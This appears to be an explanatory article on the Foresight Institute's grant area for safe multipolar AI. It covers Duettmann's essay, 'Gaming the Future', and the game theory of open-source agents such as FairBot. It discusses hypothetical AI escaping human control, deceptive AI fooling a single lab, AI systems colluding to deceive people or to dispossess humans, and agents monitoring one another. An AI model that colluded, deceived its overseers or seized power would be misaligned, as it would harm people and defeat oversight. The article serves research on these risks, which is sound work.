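# Safe multipolar AI: the Foresight Institute's research area on cooperation among many humans and AI systems

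## What the research area asks for, and why many AI systems rather than one

The Foresight Institute is a research non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that has promoted early-stage technologies, from molecular machines to brain-computer interfaces, since 1986. In August 2023 it opened a grant programme for AI safety, and one area of that programme funds research on how a world with many powerful AI systems could stay safe.

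In a multipolar world, many AI systems, people and institutions hold power and none can overrule all the others. In a unipolar world, one actor, human or AI, can; an AI in that position is called a singleton. Allison Duettmann, who started the grant programme as the institute's chief executive, places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum in her essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. At the unipolar end, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar end, AI agents, people and hybrids of the two cooperate through shared protocols, institutions and norms. Cases in between include a few governments that each run a national AI project, and companies and non-profits that build AI together.

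### The prisoner's dilemma

A simple game illustrates much of the worry about the multipolar end. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They could be two AI developers, where cooperating means finishing the safety tests and defecting means releasing early. Each cell lists the first player's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
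|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first player does better by defecting in both cases, and the second player has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own move.

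Both players would still prefer 3 each. A change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is therefore Pareto-preferred. Moving from 1, 1 to 5, 0 is not, even though the total rises from 2 to 5, because the lone cooperator drops from 1 to 0. A multipolar trap is a situation like this one, with any number of players, where if each party makes its best move given the others' moves, all of them end up worse off than they could have been.

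A ruler over both players could end the trap with a fine of 3 points for defecting. A lone defector then gets 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and a player who defects against a defector gets −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. So each player scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any fine above 2 would work. A unipolar world has the same appeal on a larger scale. Someone who prefers a multipolar world has to find another way to penalize defection, or show that the ruler would do more harm than the trap.

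### Duettmann's case

Duettmann tries both. She also co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, a book on how to keep many agents cooperative. The essay is shorter and advocates more cautiously. She probably wrote the essay in the first half of 2025, since she discusses the Stargate data-centre programme and DeepSeek's models as new. The grant programme was more than a year old by then.

Many forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, within two to five years. In Duettmann's account, most of the plausible scenarios on that timescale end with one actor dominant, either because the leading laboratories work closely with a government or come under its ownership, or because a single AI escapes human control. By default, people assume that such outcomes are both more likely and safer than a multipolar one, and Duettmann mostly disputes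 that they are safer.

She concedes four dangers in a multipolar world. AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools could spread until many actors could threaten civilization. Some actor might attempt a takeover at any moment, so the peace would never be secure. Societies could get stuck in multipolar traps. Finally, the United States might use its lead to take over and spread Enlightenment values worldwide, but it could lose that chance if China catches up or sabotages American work. She calls this last danger geopolitical urgency. It differs from the other three because it is a reason to hurry towards a unipolar world, but gives little evidence of how dangerous a multipolar one would be to live in.

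Her list of arguments against a unipolar world is longer, and some are better supported than others. The best argued concerns first strikes. Several rival powers already hold weapons that could destroy civilization. If one of them seemed about to gain permanent control over the others through AI, the others would have a motive to attack before it succeeded. A credible attempt might be enough to provoke them, even if it would have failed. Each step of this argument is plausible, but it applies only to the transition to a unipolar world, not to how safe that world would be once it existed. It also weakens the case for geopolitical urgency on her other list, because a hurried American takeover could provoke such a strike.

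Duettmann argues, without giving evidence, that power corrupts an organisation from within because the more power it holds, the more its members fight over it, and the ruthless tend to win. Her evidence on single points of failure is firmer, but it comes from software. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, isolates the parts of a computer system so that an attacker who breaks into one gains little access to the rest. Mathematical proofs support that isolation, and systems built on seL4 withstood attackers in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. This is good evidence about software, but Duettmann relies on analogy to apply it to institutions, which may not behave the same way.

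She also argues that a deceptive AI could fool one organisation more easily, since a single organisation would spend less on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) than an ecosystem would. She can cite the flaws that the public found in released models after the companies' own testers had missed them. A reader's comment under the essay adds that several frontier AIs of unrelated design would be less likely to collude in deceiving people, and that people might decide the outcome of a conflict between two AIs even if they could not defeat either one alone. The same reader concedes that having more systems raises the chance that at least one is badly aligned.

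Duettmann offers little support for her remaining claims. She says in one sentence that central control could permanently embed values that much of the world rejects. This is at least close to true by definition, since nobody in a unipolar world could overrule a mistaken ruler. She also claims that large institutions drift from their missions and stifle progress, and her only example, which she doesn't elaborate on, is institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Finally, she writes that unipolar governance has historically gone together with totalitarianism and even genocide, but she cites no cases. No government has ever ruled the whole world, so any precedent would have to be a state that was unipolar at home but had rivals abroad, which is a rather different situation.

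Of the dangers of her own multipolar approach, she addresses traps most fully. Personal AI assistants could search for mutually beneficial deals, negotiate them and make it easier to hold everyone to the terms, so that cooperation would no longer need a central broker. In terms of the payoff table, she wants the fine to come from agreements that the players make among themselves. For cyberattacks, she proposes better security engineering. None of the technologies she proposes defends against engineered pathogens, although pathogens head her list of multipolar dangers and are the case where a single defector could do the most harm.

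Duettmann finds the two sets of risks hard to weigh against each other and says only that the multipolar world might prove "the lesser evil". She thinks people explore it too little. She relies on the number of unaddressed unipolar risks when she calls that scenario's popularity odd, but a count of seven against four doesn't show which scenario is worse, because one likely catastrophe can outweigh many remote ones.

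She offers a checklist, which she calls "highly speculative", of factors that affect which world is more likely. Export controls and cheap, capable models like DeepSeek's could spread AI development across countries, while sudden nationalisation could centralise it. The cost of computing power favours large centralised projects, but more efficient hardware might let strong models run on small devices. She thinks current developments are compatible with either outcome.

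### Regulation in the two kinds of world

Lisa Thiergart made a narrower comparison at a workshop that the institute held in San Francisco in May 2024. At the time, she worked on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI. MIRI doubts that anyone will learn how to align AI reliably before AGI arrives, so it wants regulation to allow more time. According to the summary of her talk in Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI:Cryptography, Security, and Multipolar Scenarios Workshop* (2024), a unipolar world is more likely to have a single set of rules. In a multipolar world, different players would write different rules, which would make international coordination and multilateral regulators more necessary. Thiergart thought a multipolar world could also bring more diverse defences and perhaps faster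 innovation, but that it could lead to an arms race or a race to the bottom.

In a race to the bottom, governments are the players in the payoff table. They cooperate by adopting strict rules and defect by adopting lax ones that lure developers away from stricter countries. This is a serious problem for anyone whose plan depends on delay, because a pause in one country gains little time if developers elsewhere carry on. Even the faster innovation that Thiergart lists as an opportunity could use up the time that MIRI hopes to gain. Duettmann comes closest to an answer when she suggests that AI assistants might help states reach high-stakes agreements and check that everyone will keep them, but she does not develop the idea.

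### How the request for projects changed

In its August 2023 call, the institute offered a combined $1–1.2 million a year for three areas: neurotechnology, computer security and "Safe Multipolar AI scenarios and Multi-Agent games". For the third area, it wanted game theory and simulations with many agents, scenarios that avoid collusion and deception, and approaches to principal-agent problems. These problems arise when one party, the principal, asks another, the agent, to do something and their interests or information differ. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms their principals or outsiders. The payoff table does not show this harm to outsiders, since two pricing programs may reach 3 and 3 by overcharging customers whose losses appear in none of the four cells.

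This first call was exploratory. It invited applicants to study why the area might be a poor one to fund, and in an appeal for more money, the Foresight Institute said it could fail by choosing areas that turn out not to matter for AI safety. The first ten grants were small, totaling $440,000 across all three areas, and the institute turned away another twelve applications that it thought worth supporting.

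In November 2024 Foresight added a fourth area, on automating research and forecasting, and *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* gave the yearly total as $1.5–2 million. By January 2025 the total was $4.5–5.5 million, according to Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The topics were still mostly game theory, collusion and principal-agent problems, but Foresight no longer invited arguments against the area and had dropped "multipolar" from its title, which was now "Safe Multi-Agent Scenarios". The two words mean different things, since a company that runs a thousand AI agents of its own has a multi-agent system, but the world would still be unipolar if that company could overrule everyone else.

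The larger change of substance came in the spring of 2025, when the institute began to ask for three specific kinds of project:

- AI that helps people to negotiate and mediate, with safeguards against manipulation and exploitation
- autonomous agents that find, negotiate and enforce mutually beneficial deals between people and other AI systems
- AI that helps groups to coordinate around preferences that their members share

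Foresight Institute now described the aim as upgrading the norms, laws, rights and institutions through which people already cooperate, and it particularly wanted prototypes. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) set "a far higher standard for selection" for proposals outside the listed directions. The emphasis had moved from asking whether a safe multipolar world is possible to building parts for one. "Enforce" is the important word in the list, because an agent that can penalize defectors changes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while one that only finds good deals does not.

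At the end of 2025 the institute reorganised its grants around shared offices in Berlin and San Francisco, which it calls Nodes. The launch post, *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, lists seven areas, including longevity and nanotechnology. "Decentralized & Cooperative AI" continues the multipolar work. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, in mid-2026 grants across all seven areas totalled about $3 million a year, and most were between $10,000 and $100,000.

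| Period | Name of the area | Areas in the programme | Yearly total for all areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Safe Multipolar AI scenarios and Multi-Agent games | 3 | $1–1.2 million |
| 2025 | Safe Multi-Agent Scenarios | 4 | $4.5–5.5 million |
| Mid-2026 | Decentralized & Cooperative AI | 7 | about $3 million |

These totals cover the whole programme, and the calls do not divide them by area. An even split would have given the multipolar area between $330,000 and $400,000 a year in 2023, a little over $1 million in 2025 and about $430,000 in mid-2026, though the real shares may have been quite different. Larger funders have meanwhile entered the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can help people and other AI systems cooperate, has announced a separate $10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety with partners including Google DeepMind and Schmidt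 Sciences.

In its latest call, which closed on 31 October 2026, the Foresight Institute sought work on "supercollaboration and decentralized alignment". The first term echoes its "Supercooperation" workshops, one of which it held with the Cooperative AI Foundation in Seoul in July 2026, on AI for democratic decision-making. Under supercollaboration, the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* calls for tools for very large groups of people and AIs, and incentive schemes that participants cannot easily game. Decentralized alignment covers ways to align capable AI without a central authority, such as agents that monitor and cross-check one another. The institute wants proposals to combine the two, because whatever makes cooperation easier can also make collusion easier. Typical grants run from $30,000 to $100,000, and the institute gives no yearly total. It expects reviews to take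 about three months, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027.

It suggests one foundation for such work, the AI researcher Andrew Critch's idea of boundaries as Schelling points. A Schelling point is an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two people who have lost each other in a station may both head for the big clock. Agents with very different values might never agree on a common goal, but they could perhaps agree on which boundaries around a person, a community or a computer system not to cross. Each would then have a protected position to fall back on if cooperation failed.

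The proposal has a gap, because Schelling points help players choose among several equilibria, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both defect. If a player still gets 5 for crossing a boundary and 3 for respecting it, as in the payoff table, shared expectations alone will not protect the boundary. Something must first lower the 5, such as better locks, the prospect of future dealings or a credible threat of punishment. Once mutual respect is also an equilibrium, a well-chosen boundary could help the players find it.

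## How "Gaming the Future" proposes to keep many agents cooperative

The grant calls barely explain what would make crossing a boundary unprofitable. Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a 182-page book by Duettmann, the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and the institute's co-founder Christine Peterson, explains this much more fully. It came out in 2022, and Duettmann began posting a revised version on the forum LessWrong in October 2024. The same three people had already presented most of the argument at a 2017 colloquium on catastrophic risk, in a paper published as Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2018), *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*.

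Both editions contain the core argument and the main safeguards. The revision, which Duettmann (2024) calls "much simplified" in *Gaming the Future*, has seven chapters instead of ten and makes weaker claims about blockchains. Foresight Institute's *Overview*, the second chapter of the 2022 edition, says that blockchain "makes institutions incorruptible" and that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, democratize the right of contract. The revised summary drops the claim about blockchain and says only that smart contracts "might" democratize that right. Both online versions now have the same passages on AI negotiators and on agents that read one another's source code, some of which may have been written after 2022.

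### From differing values to voluntary cooperation

"Gaming the Future" starts from the fact that people want different things, and it expects AI systems to want stranger things. Maximizing the total good would require measuring everyone's gains and losses on one scale. That is hard for two people, and the text questions whether it means much for two minds of very different design. Suppose Alice wants a change that she says would help her more than it would hurt Bob. Bob has no reason to accept her estimate and will resist. Alice knows this, so each has a motive to act first.

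If Alice and Bob can both refuse a change, it goes ahead only when each expects to do at least as well by their own standards, so their gains don't have to be measured on a common scale. Voluntary interactions therefore tend to be Pareto-preferred. Peterson and colleagues add the word "imperfectly". This qualification is necessary because people misjudge deals, and deals can hurt outsiders who weren't consulted.

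Whether an interaction counts as voluntary depends on what rights people have. If a factory's smoke drifts over a farm, for example, whether the farmer has suffered an involuntary interaction depends on who has rights over the air. *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of the Foresight Institute's 2022 edition, accepts that voluntarism does not by itself determine these rights. It treats control over one's own body as settled, but says people will have to negotiate most other rights, including property in space. The revision compares such rules to the age of majority, where 18 is arbitrary but works because everyone expects everyone else to use it.

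Voluntarism itself could become a Schelling point in the same way. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, compares it to a river that two warring states accept as their border, and to the US Constitution, which neither American party thinks ideal but both leave alone because they fear what a new constitutional convention might produce. Similarly, an agent that could sometimes gain by coercion may uphold the rule against it because a weaker rule would free everyone else to coerce too.

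This reasoning doesn't apply to a party that has nothing to fear from the others. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, acknowledges that the Schelling point can collapse once a single entity is so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger. The book's theory of cooperation therefore works only in a multipolar world.

Duettmann cites the long decline in violence and the fall in extreme poverty as evidence that voluntarism has served people well. Around 1820, nine people in ten lived on less than $1.90 a day; in 2015, about one in ten did. These gains don't show how much voluntary exchange contributed to them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the authors' source on the decline in violence, attributes part of it to states that established a monopoly on force, which complicates an argument against central rulers.

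The last step is to add AI systems to civilization rather than replace it with a singleton. "Gaming the Future" describes civilization as already a superintelligence, in the sense that it solves problems no individual could, and as one that serves human interests because people can refuse what doesn't suit them. Peterson and colleagues support this step by arguing that if designers will have enough control over the first very powerful AI to give it the right goal, they could use that control to spread the technology among many owners whose systems check one another.

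The argument is less decisive than it looks, because giving a system a goal and preventing any system from dominating are different engineering problems, and success at one would not guarantee success at the other. Still, the possible benefit is large. According to *Welcome New Players*, people "need not worry" about the goals of AI systems in a voluntary multipolar world. An AI that wants more resources is harmless if it can get them only by offering something in return. Safety then depends entirely on whatever stops it from simply taking them.

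### Why a credible takeover invites a first strike

Duettmann's argument about first strikes is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a nuclear-armed government values the present balance of power at 10, a war it starts at 2, and permanent rule by a rival at 0. If it thinks the rival's AI project will lead to such rule with probability *p*, then waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average. Once *p* passes 0.8, waiting is worth less than 2 and the government does better by attacking. A government that dreaded rule by a rival enough to value it at −10 would attack once *p* passed 0.4.

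Since *p* is only a belief, a project that could never have worked might still start the war. The rival can make the same calculation and may decide to disable the government's weapons before the government reaches its threshold. This is first-strike instability, in which neither side wants a war but each fears that the other will start one. The argument is in both editions, and *Welcome New Players* extends it to a takeover by an AI that no government controls.

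The calculation assumes that the government sees the takeover coming and that an attack could stop it. A fast or secret takeover might meet neither condition. The prospect of attack could also deter people from attempting a takeover, which would make the world safer. But "Gaming the Future" concludes that nobody should let a sudden move to a unipolar world become plausible. That conclusion doesn't depend on war being certain, because even a modest chance of nuclear war is bad enough. Some of the safeguards in the book have the same problem.

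### Divided power and collective security

"Gaming the Future" takes the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, as its model for dealing with a player that is too powerful. The settlement let each state decide religious practice within its borders. It also obliged certain powers to defend the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, and anyone injured by a breach of the peace could call on them. Duettmann sees this as an early form of collective security, in which all members treat a threat to one as a threat to all. She calls the result "antifragile" because an attempt to grab power would unite the others against it.

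Collective security works better when strength is spread evenly. Among ten equal powers, any two can outmatch a single aggressor. If one power has 45 per cent of the strength and the other nine share the rest equally, eight of the nine must act together, and each would prefer to let the others do the fighting. Collective security can thus become a multipolar trap when it is most needed. The Empire survived until 1806, but Europe fought several large wars in between, so the settlement was better at preserving many powers than at keeping the peace.

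The US Constitution divides government power by giving each official limited authority, setting the branches against each other and leaving many decisions to the states. This makes government slower, which "Gaming the Future" considers worth accepting to avoid tyranny. The book acknowledges that the arrangement hasn't held perfectly. Duettmann notes that decisions have moved from the states to the federal level, and that a 1976 provision for emergency powers had led to 35 simultaneous states of emergency by 2020. The example still supports a modest aim that runs through the whole book, which is to avoid the worst outcomes and leave later generations able to correct the rest.

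### Mutual monitoring

Unlike Duettmann's later essay, *Gaming the Future* offers a defence against engineered pathogens, though its authors are afraid of that defence. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes an "active shield", a network of sensors and machines that would detect dangerous uses of biotechnology or nanotechnology and stop them by force. The sensors would have to reach into small laboratories and possibly private homes. They would encrypt what they recorded, and software would reveal only what met criteria that everyone had agreed in advance, much as a sniffer dog reacts only to the explosives in a bag. Many parties would run parts of the network and watch each other's parts. If one part misused its power, the rest would overpower it.

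The nearest precedent is ThinThread, a prototype built by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It would have kept data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause, but it lost out to a more intrusive programme without those protections. Privacy violations may also be harder to detect than unlawful force. Other parts of the shield can detect when one part uses force unlawfully, but they may not detect when it leaks private information, and the encryption that protects people's privacy makes such leaks harder to catch.

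A world with an active shield might also no longer be multipolar. Peterson and colleagues write that the system would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force". They answer that no single party would control it. That may be enough while the parties stay independent, but if most of them colluded, they would control something very like a singleton. Peterson and colleagues also fear that the shield could amount to a permanent military takeover, and they note that the United States and China would have to give up considerable power for it to work. They want everyone to deploy it at the same moment, because a country that finished first could use it to attack the others, but they write that they "have no simple answer to this problem."

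Designing an enforcement system in advance is also in tension with the authors' admiration for spontaneous order, which nobody plans, as they acknowledge. *Iterate the Game* lists physical enforcement, a property-rights regime and a commercial system based on cryptography as departures from spontaneous order, while the revision mentions only physical enforcement. The authors reply that doing nothing also shapes the future, and that automated weapons, insecure computers and a race for AI could leave later generations with no choices at all. This is a good reason to design something, but whether it should be an active shield depends on how the risk of abuse compares with the risk of a pandemic that the shield would have stopped. The authors don't estimate either risk.

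### Computer security and control over agents

The digital safeguards are more developed. According to the revised chapter *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, near-perfect boundaries are easy to build in software, whereas a strong enough force can break any physical wall. Problems arise when engineers make openings in those boundaries so that programs can work together. On most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it, so a program that only needs access to a list to sort it could delete every file that person owns.

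Under the principle of least authority, a program gets only the access it needs for the task, in this case the list. The seL4 microkernel enforces this with "capabilities", unforgeable tokens that each let the holder use one particular resource. A hostile program without a token for the other files can't access them, however clever it is, which makes the method attractive as a defence against AI systems that may be smarter than their makers.

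The proofs about seL4 assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and software that runs on top of the kernel can still have flaws. Adoption is the bigger obstacle. Peterson and colleagues observed that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that young companies had little reason to use them while attackers went after larger targets. By the time a company is large enough to attract attacks, its insecure software is expensive to replace. They suggest running old programs in sealed compartments on secure systems, so that secure software can gradually replace them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defenders would have a further handicap because a defensive AI has to stay within the law.

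Least authority can't ensure that an agent uses its permissions well. To address this, *Welcome New Players* lists six ways a principal can influence an agent. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to buy medicines. It can select an agent with a good record, inspect how it works, permit it to buy only from approved suppliers, explain what the medicines are for, reward good purchases and monitor the deliveries. Each method covers gaps in the others. A list of approved suppliers won't stop the agent from favouring one that pays it a kickback, but monitoring prices might reveal the kickback, and a well-designed reward might make it not worth taking.

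People also restrain each other through shame and their limited ability to lie, and "Gaming the Future" concedes that AI agents may have neither. Collusion between agents would undermine several of the six methods, most obviously if the hospital relied on one AI to monitor another.

### Where consent and mutual benefit come apart

One reader of the revision used the ultimatum game to object to the link between voluntary and Pareto-preferred changes. In the game, two players have ten tokens to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A split of nine and one is Pareto-preferred to no deal because both players gain. But a player who always accepts one token can expect never to be offered more, so it can be sensible to refuse, and that voluntary choice blocks a Pareto-preferred change.

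The authors accepted this objection but still defended voluntary cooperation as a strategy, whether or not it always leads to Pareto-preferred outcomes. They conceded little, because the objection shows only that some good deals will fail. They also borrowed the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that people will quarrel less over shares as the total grows. Refusing a tenth of ten tokens means giving up one token, while refusing a tenth of a thousand means giving up a hundred. But having more to lose by refusing also helps whoever gets to propose the split. If AI systems become better than people at committing to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a danger that *Welcome New Players* mentions, they could end up with most of the gains.

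A more practical difficulty is that almost every large reform makes somebody worse off. A simpler American tax code would help most taxpayers but hurt Intuit, which sells tax-filing software. If every loser had a veto, very little would change. The winners could sometimes compensate the losers, but it is hard to organize millions of taxpayers to pay off one company, and doing so would encourage other companies to obstruct reform.

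Duettmann prefers to let new institutions compete with old ones. The Thiel Fellowship, for example, draws talented students away from universities into an entrepreneurship programme. If the new institution turns out to be worse, it fails and the old one remains, whereas abolishing universities might destroy something irreplaceable. This is a sensible case for caution, but a newcomer that succeeds leaves the old institution worse off without its consent. "Gaming the Future" evidently accepts such losses as long as nobody uses force, since preventing them would mean forbidding competition. Voluntarism therefore doesn't protect anyone from being outcompeted, which could happen to nearly everyone with AI in the market.

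### Losing influence without coercion

"Gaming the Future" offers comparative advantage as its main reassurance. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, in an hour an AI might be able to make 100 units of good A or 100 of good B, while a person could make 1 of A or 2 of B.

| | Good A per hour | Good B per hour | Cost of making one B |
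|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 100 | 1 A |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 A |

The AI gives up one A for each B it makes, and the person gives up only half an A. So the person should make B and trade it for A, at any rate between 0.5 and 1 A per B. At 0.75, the person works for an hour and trades 2 B for 1.5 A, when working alone would have produced 1 A. The AI gives 1.5 A for 2 B that it would have given up 2 A to make. Both are better off, as "Gaming the Future" says.

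The gains are tiny, however. If an hour of the AI's time costs $10, it can make B for $0.10 each, so nobody will pay the person more than $0.20 for an hour's work. If the AI's cost falls to $1 an hour, the ceiling falls to $0.02. Even this trade may not happen, because the two sides together gain only one unit of A, which the AI can make in 36 seconds. If finding the person, agreeing on terms and checking the work takes the AI longer than that, it is better off making everything itself. Comparative advantage guarantees that a mutually beneficial trade exists when trading is free, but the person may still earn too little to live on.

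Andrew Critch, whose idea of boundaries the institute now promotes, described where this could lead in a 2021 essay on multipolar failure. In his story, companies automate their management as well as their labour, because they would otherwise lose out to competitors that do. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and less with people, and eventually consume resources that people need to survive. No AI seizes power. Shutting down one of the companies would make little difference, because competition would lead another to take its place.

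Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and each loss of human influence can speed up the next. For instance, a government funded by taxes on automated companies has more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens, which makes it harder for citizens to win protection from the companies by voting.

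This is a serious problem for the book because every step in both accounts could be voluntary as the book uses the word. Peterson and her co-authors recognised part of the problem early on. They warned that human labour might have little or no economic value in a world with AGI, and proposed an "Inheritance Day", a one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. People would then live on capital instead of wages. A person with $200,000 invested at 5 per cent receives $10,000 a year, which would take 50,000 hours to earn at $0.20 an hour. The book gives more attention to people enhancing themselves with technology to stay useful.

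Capital would solve the problem of income if its owners could keep it. But property is safe only while those with power respect it, and *Gaming the Future*'s explanation of why they would assumes that the parties need or fear one another. AI systems might uphold voluntarism among themselves without extending it to people. European states similarly recognized each other's borders after 1648 but kept taking land overseas from peoples less able to resist.

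The best available reply is the argument about precedent in "Gaming the Future". An AI that helped to dispossess people would weaken a rule that also protects it, and might be dispossessed next. This risk could restrain AI systems that are unsure of their own position, but much less if they could all see where the dispossession would stop. The line between humans and machines is conspicuous enough to be a good Schelling point, a stopping place each system could expect the others to choose. People would then depend on the goodwill of AI systems, so the goals of those systems would matter a great deal.

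## Commitment, delegation and collusion: the game theory shared with Cooperative AI

The field of Cooperative AI studies how AI systems can help human and artificial agents cooperate, and how such cooperation fails. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), an early agenda for the field, holds that cooperation requires understanding, communication and commitment, and often institutions to support all three. It lists several ways out of a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider can change the payoffs, as a ruler does with a fine. Players may also cooperate because they expect to meet again, or because they have made binding conditional promises. The last two need no ruler, so they matter most to anyone who wants a multipolar world.

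Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among AI agents into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one of their experiments, a model trained on American driving rules pulled over to the right for an ambulance, while one trained on Indian rules pulled over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
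- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with one outcome when a Pareto-preferred one was available. This includes wars, but also the prisoner's dilemma. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share fishing grounds or pasture, even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

More capable AI will probably miscoordinate less, but conflict and collusion could get worse because they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

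### Promises that the other side can read

*Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of "Gaming the Future", illustrates conditional promises with Alice and Bob, who want to share the work on a project. Alice tells her AI agent to hand over her part as soon as Bob contributes his. Bob tells his agent to release his part within an hour of receiving Alice's. Each can inspect the other's instructions. But if the agents follow their instructions literally, neither part is ever handed over, because each agent waits for the other to go first. The agents would have to act on what they infer from each other's instructions, before receiving the other's part.

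A transparent agent, or "open-source agent" in much of the literature, is a program whose source code the other players can read before they choose a move. CliqueBot, a very simple one, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots get 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can exploit them. But a stray comment in one copy's code makes both defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

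Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analyse a less strict program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof, based on the other program's code, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No such proof exists for a program that always defects, so FairBot defects too and gets 1.

Two FairBots look as stuck as Alice's and Bob's agents, but they cooperate and get 3 each. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. For two FairBots the argument goes as follows:

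1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates. So if the statement has a proof, it is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

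The proof of the theorem used in step 4 relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which here would be "if this sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate". Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can then also prove that the sentence has a proof, and can combine the two into a proof that both FairBots cooperate. By step 2, they do. So if the sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate, which is the sentence itself. This reasoning therefore proves the sentence, and since the sentence now has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

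*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that neither designer can do better by submitting a different program. A replacement that cooperates with FairBot gets 3, and one that defects gets 1, because FairBot finds no proof and defects as well. A defector can therefore no longer get the 5 it used to get against a cooperator, although there is no ruler and the players never meet again. The Foresight Institute asks for this kind of enforcement in its grant calls.

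FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, getting a payoff of 5 while they get 0. They defend this with the example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not making its host sicker but is owed nothing in return. This defence is less reassuring when the unconditional cooperator is a trusting person.

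### Surprises and limits

FairBot as described may search forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents that give up after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. One design defects unless it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate. When *k* is large enough, two agents of this design cooperate. Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in this case, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the agents would defect.

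The opposite design cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other agent will defect. With a large *k*, two of these agents defect against each other, even though the design sounds friendlier. Löb's theorem applies equally to "both defect", so here defection is self-fulfilling. With a small *k*, such as 10 characters, the agent can't even prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0.

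Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, and becoming transparent to each other could end that cooperation. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to change their default before they become transparent. Transparency alone is therefore not a safeguard, and a multipolar world could become less cooperative as its members come to understand one another better. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out how a small library of these programs play each other. The program that always defects exploits two of the eight it is matched with, even though all eight can read its code.

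Searching for proofs is also slow. If an agent tries every string in alphabetical order, each extra character in the proof multiplies the work by the size of the alphabet. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so somebody could supply the proof in advance for the agent to check. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. The proofs are written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step.

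Other limits are harder to fix with engineering. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". One reason is that the results require each player to be certain that the code it reads is the code that will run. They also left open what happens with three or more players, who may agree that they should cooperate but disagree about how to divide the gains. Since a multipolar world has many players, this is probably the biggest gap between the theorems and their intended use.

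### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can't prove much about each other, but they can read code and assess it informally. Before they could do this, practice lagged far behind theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that received each other's source code, analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

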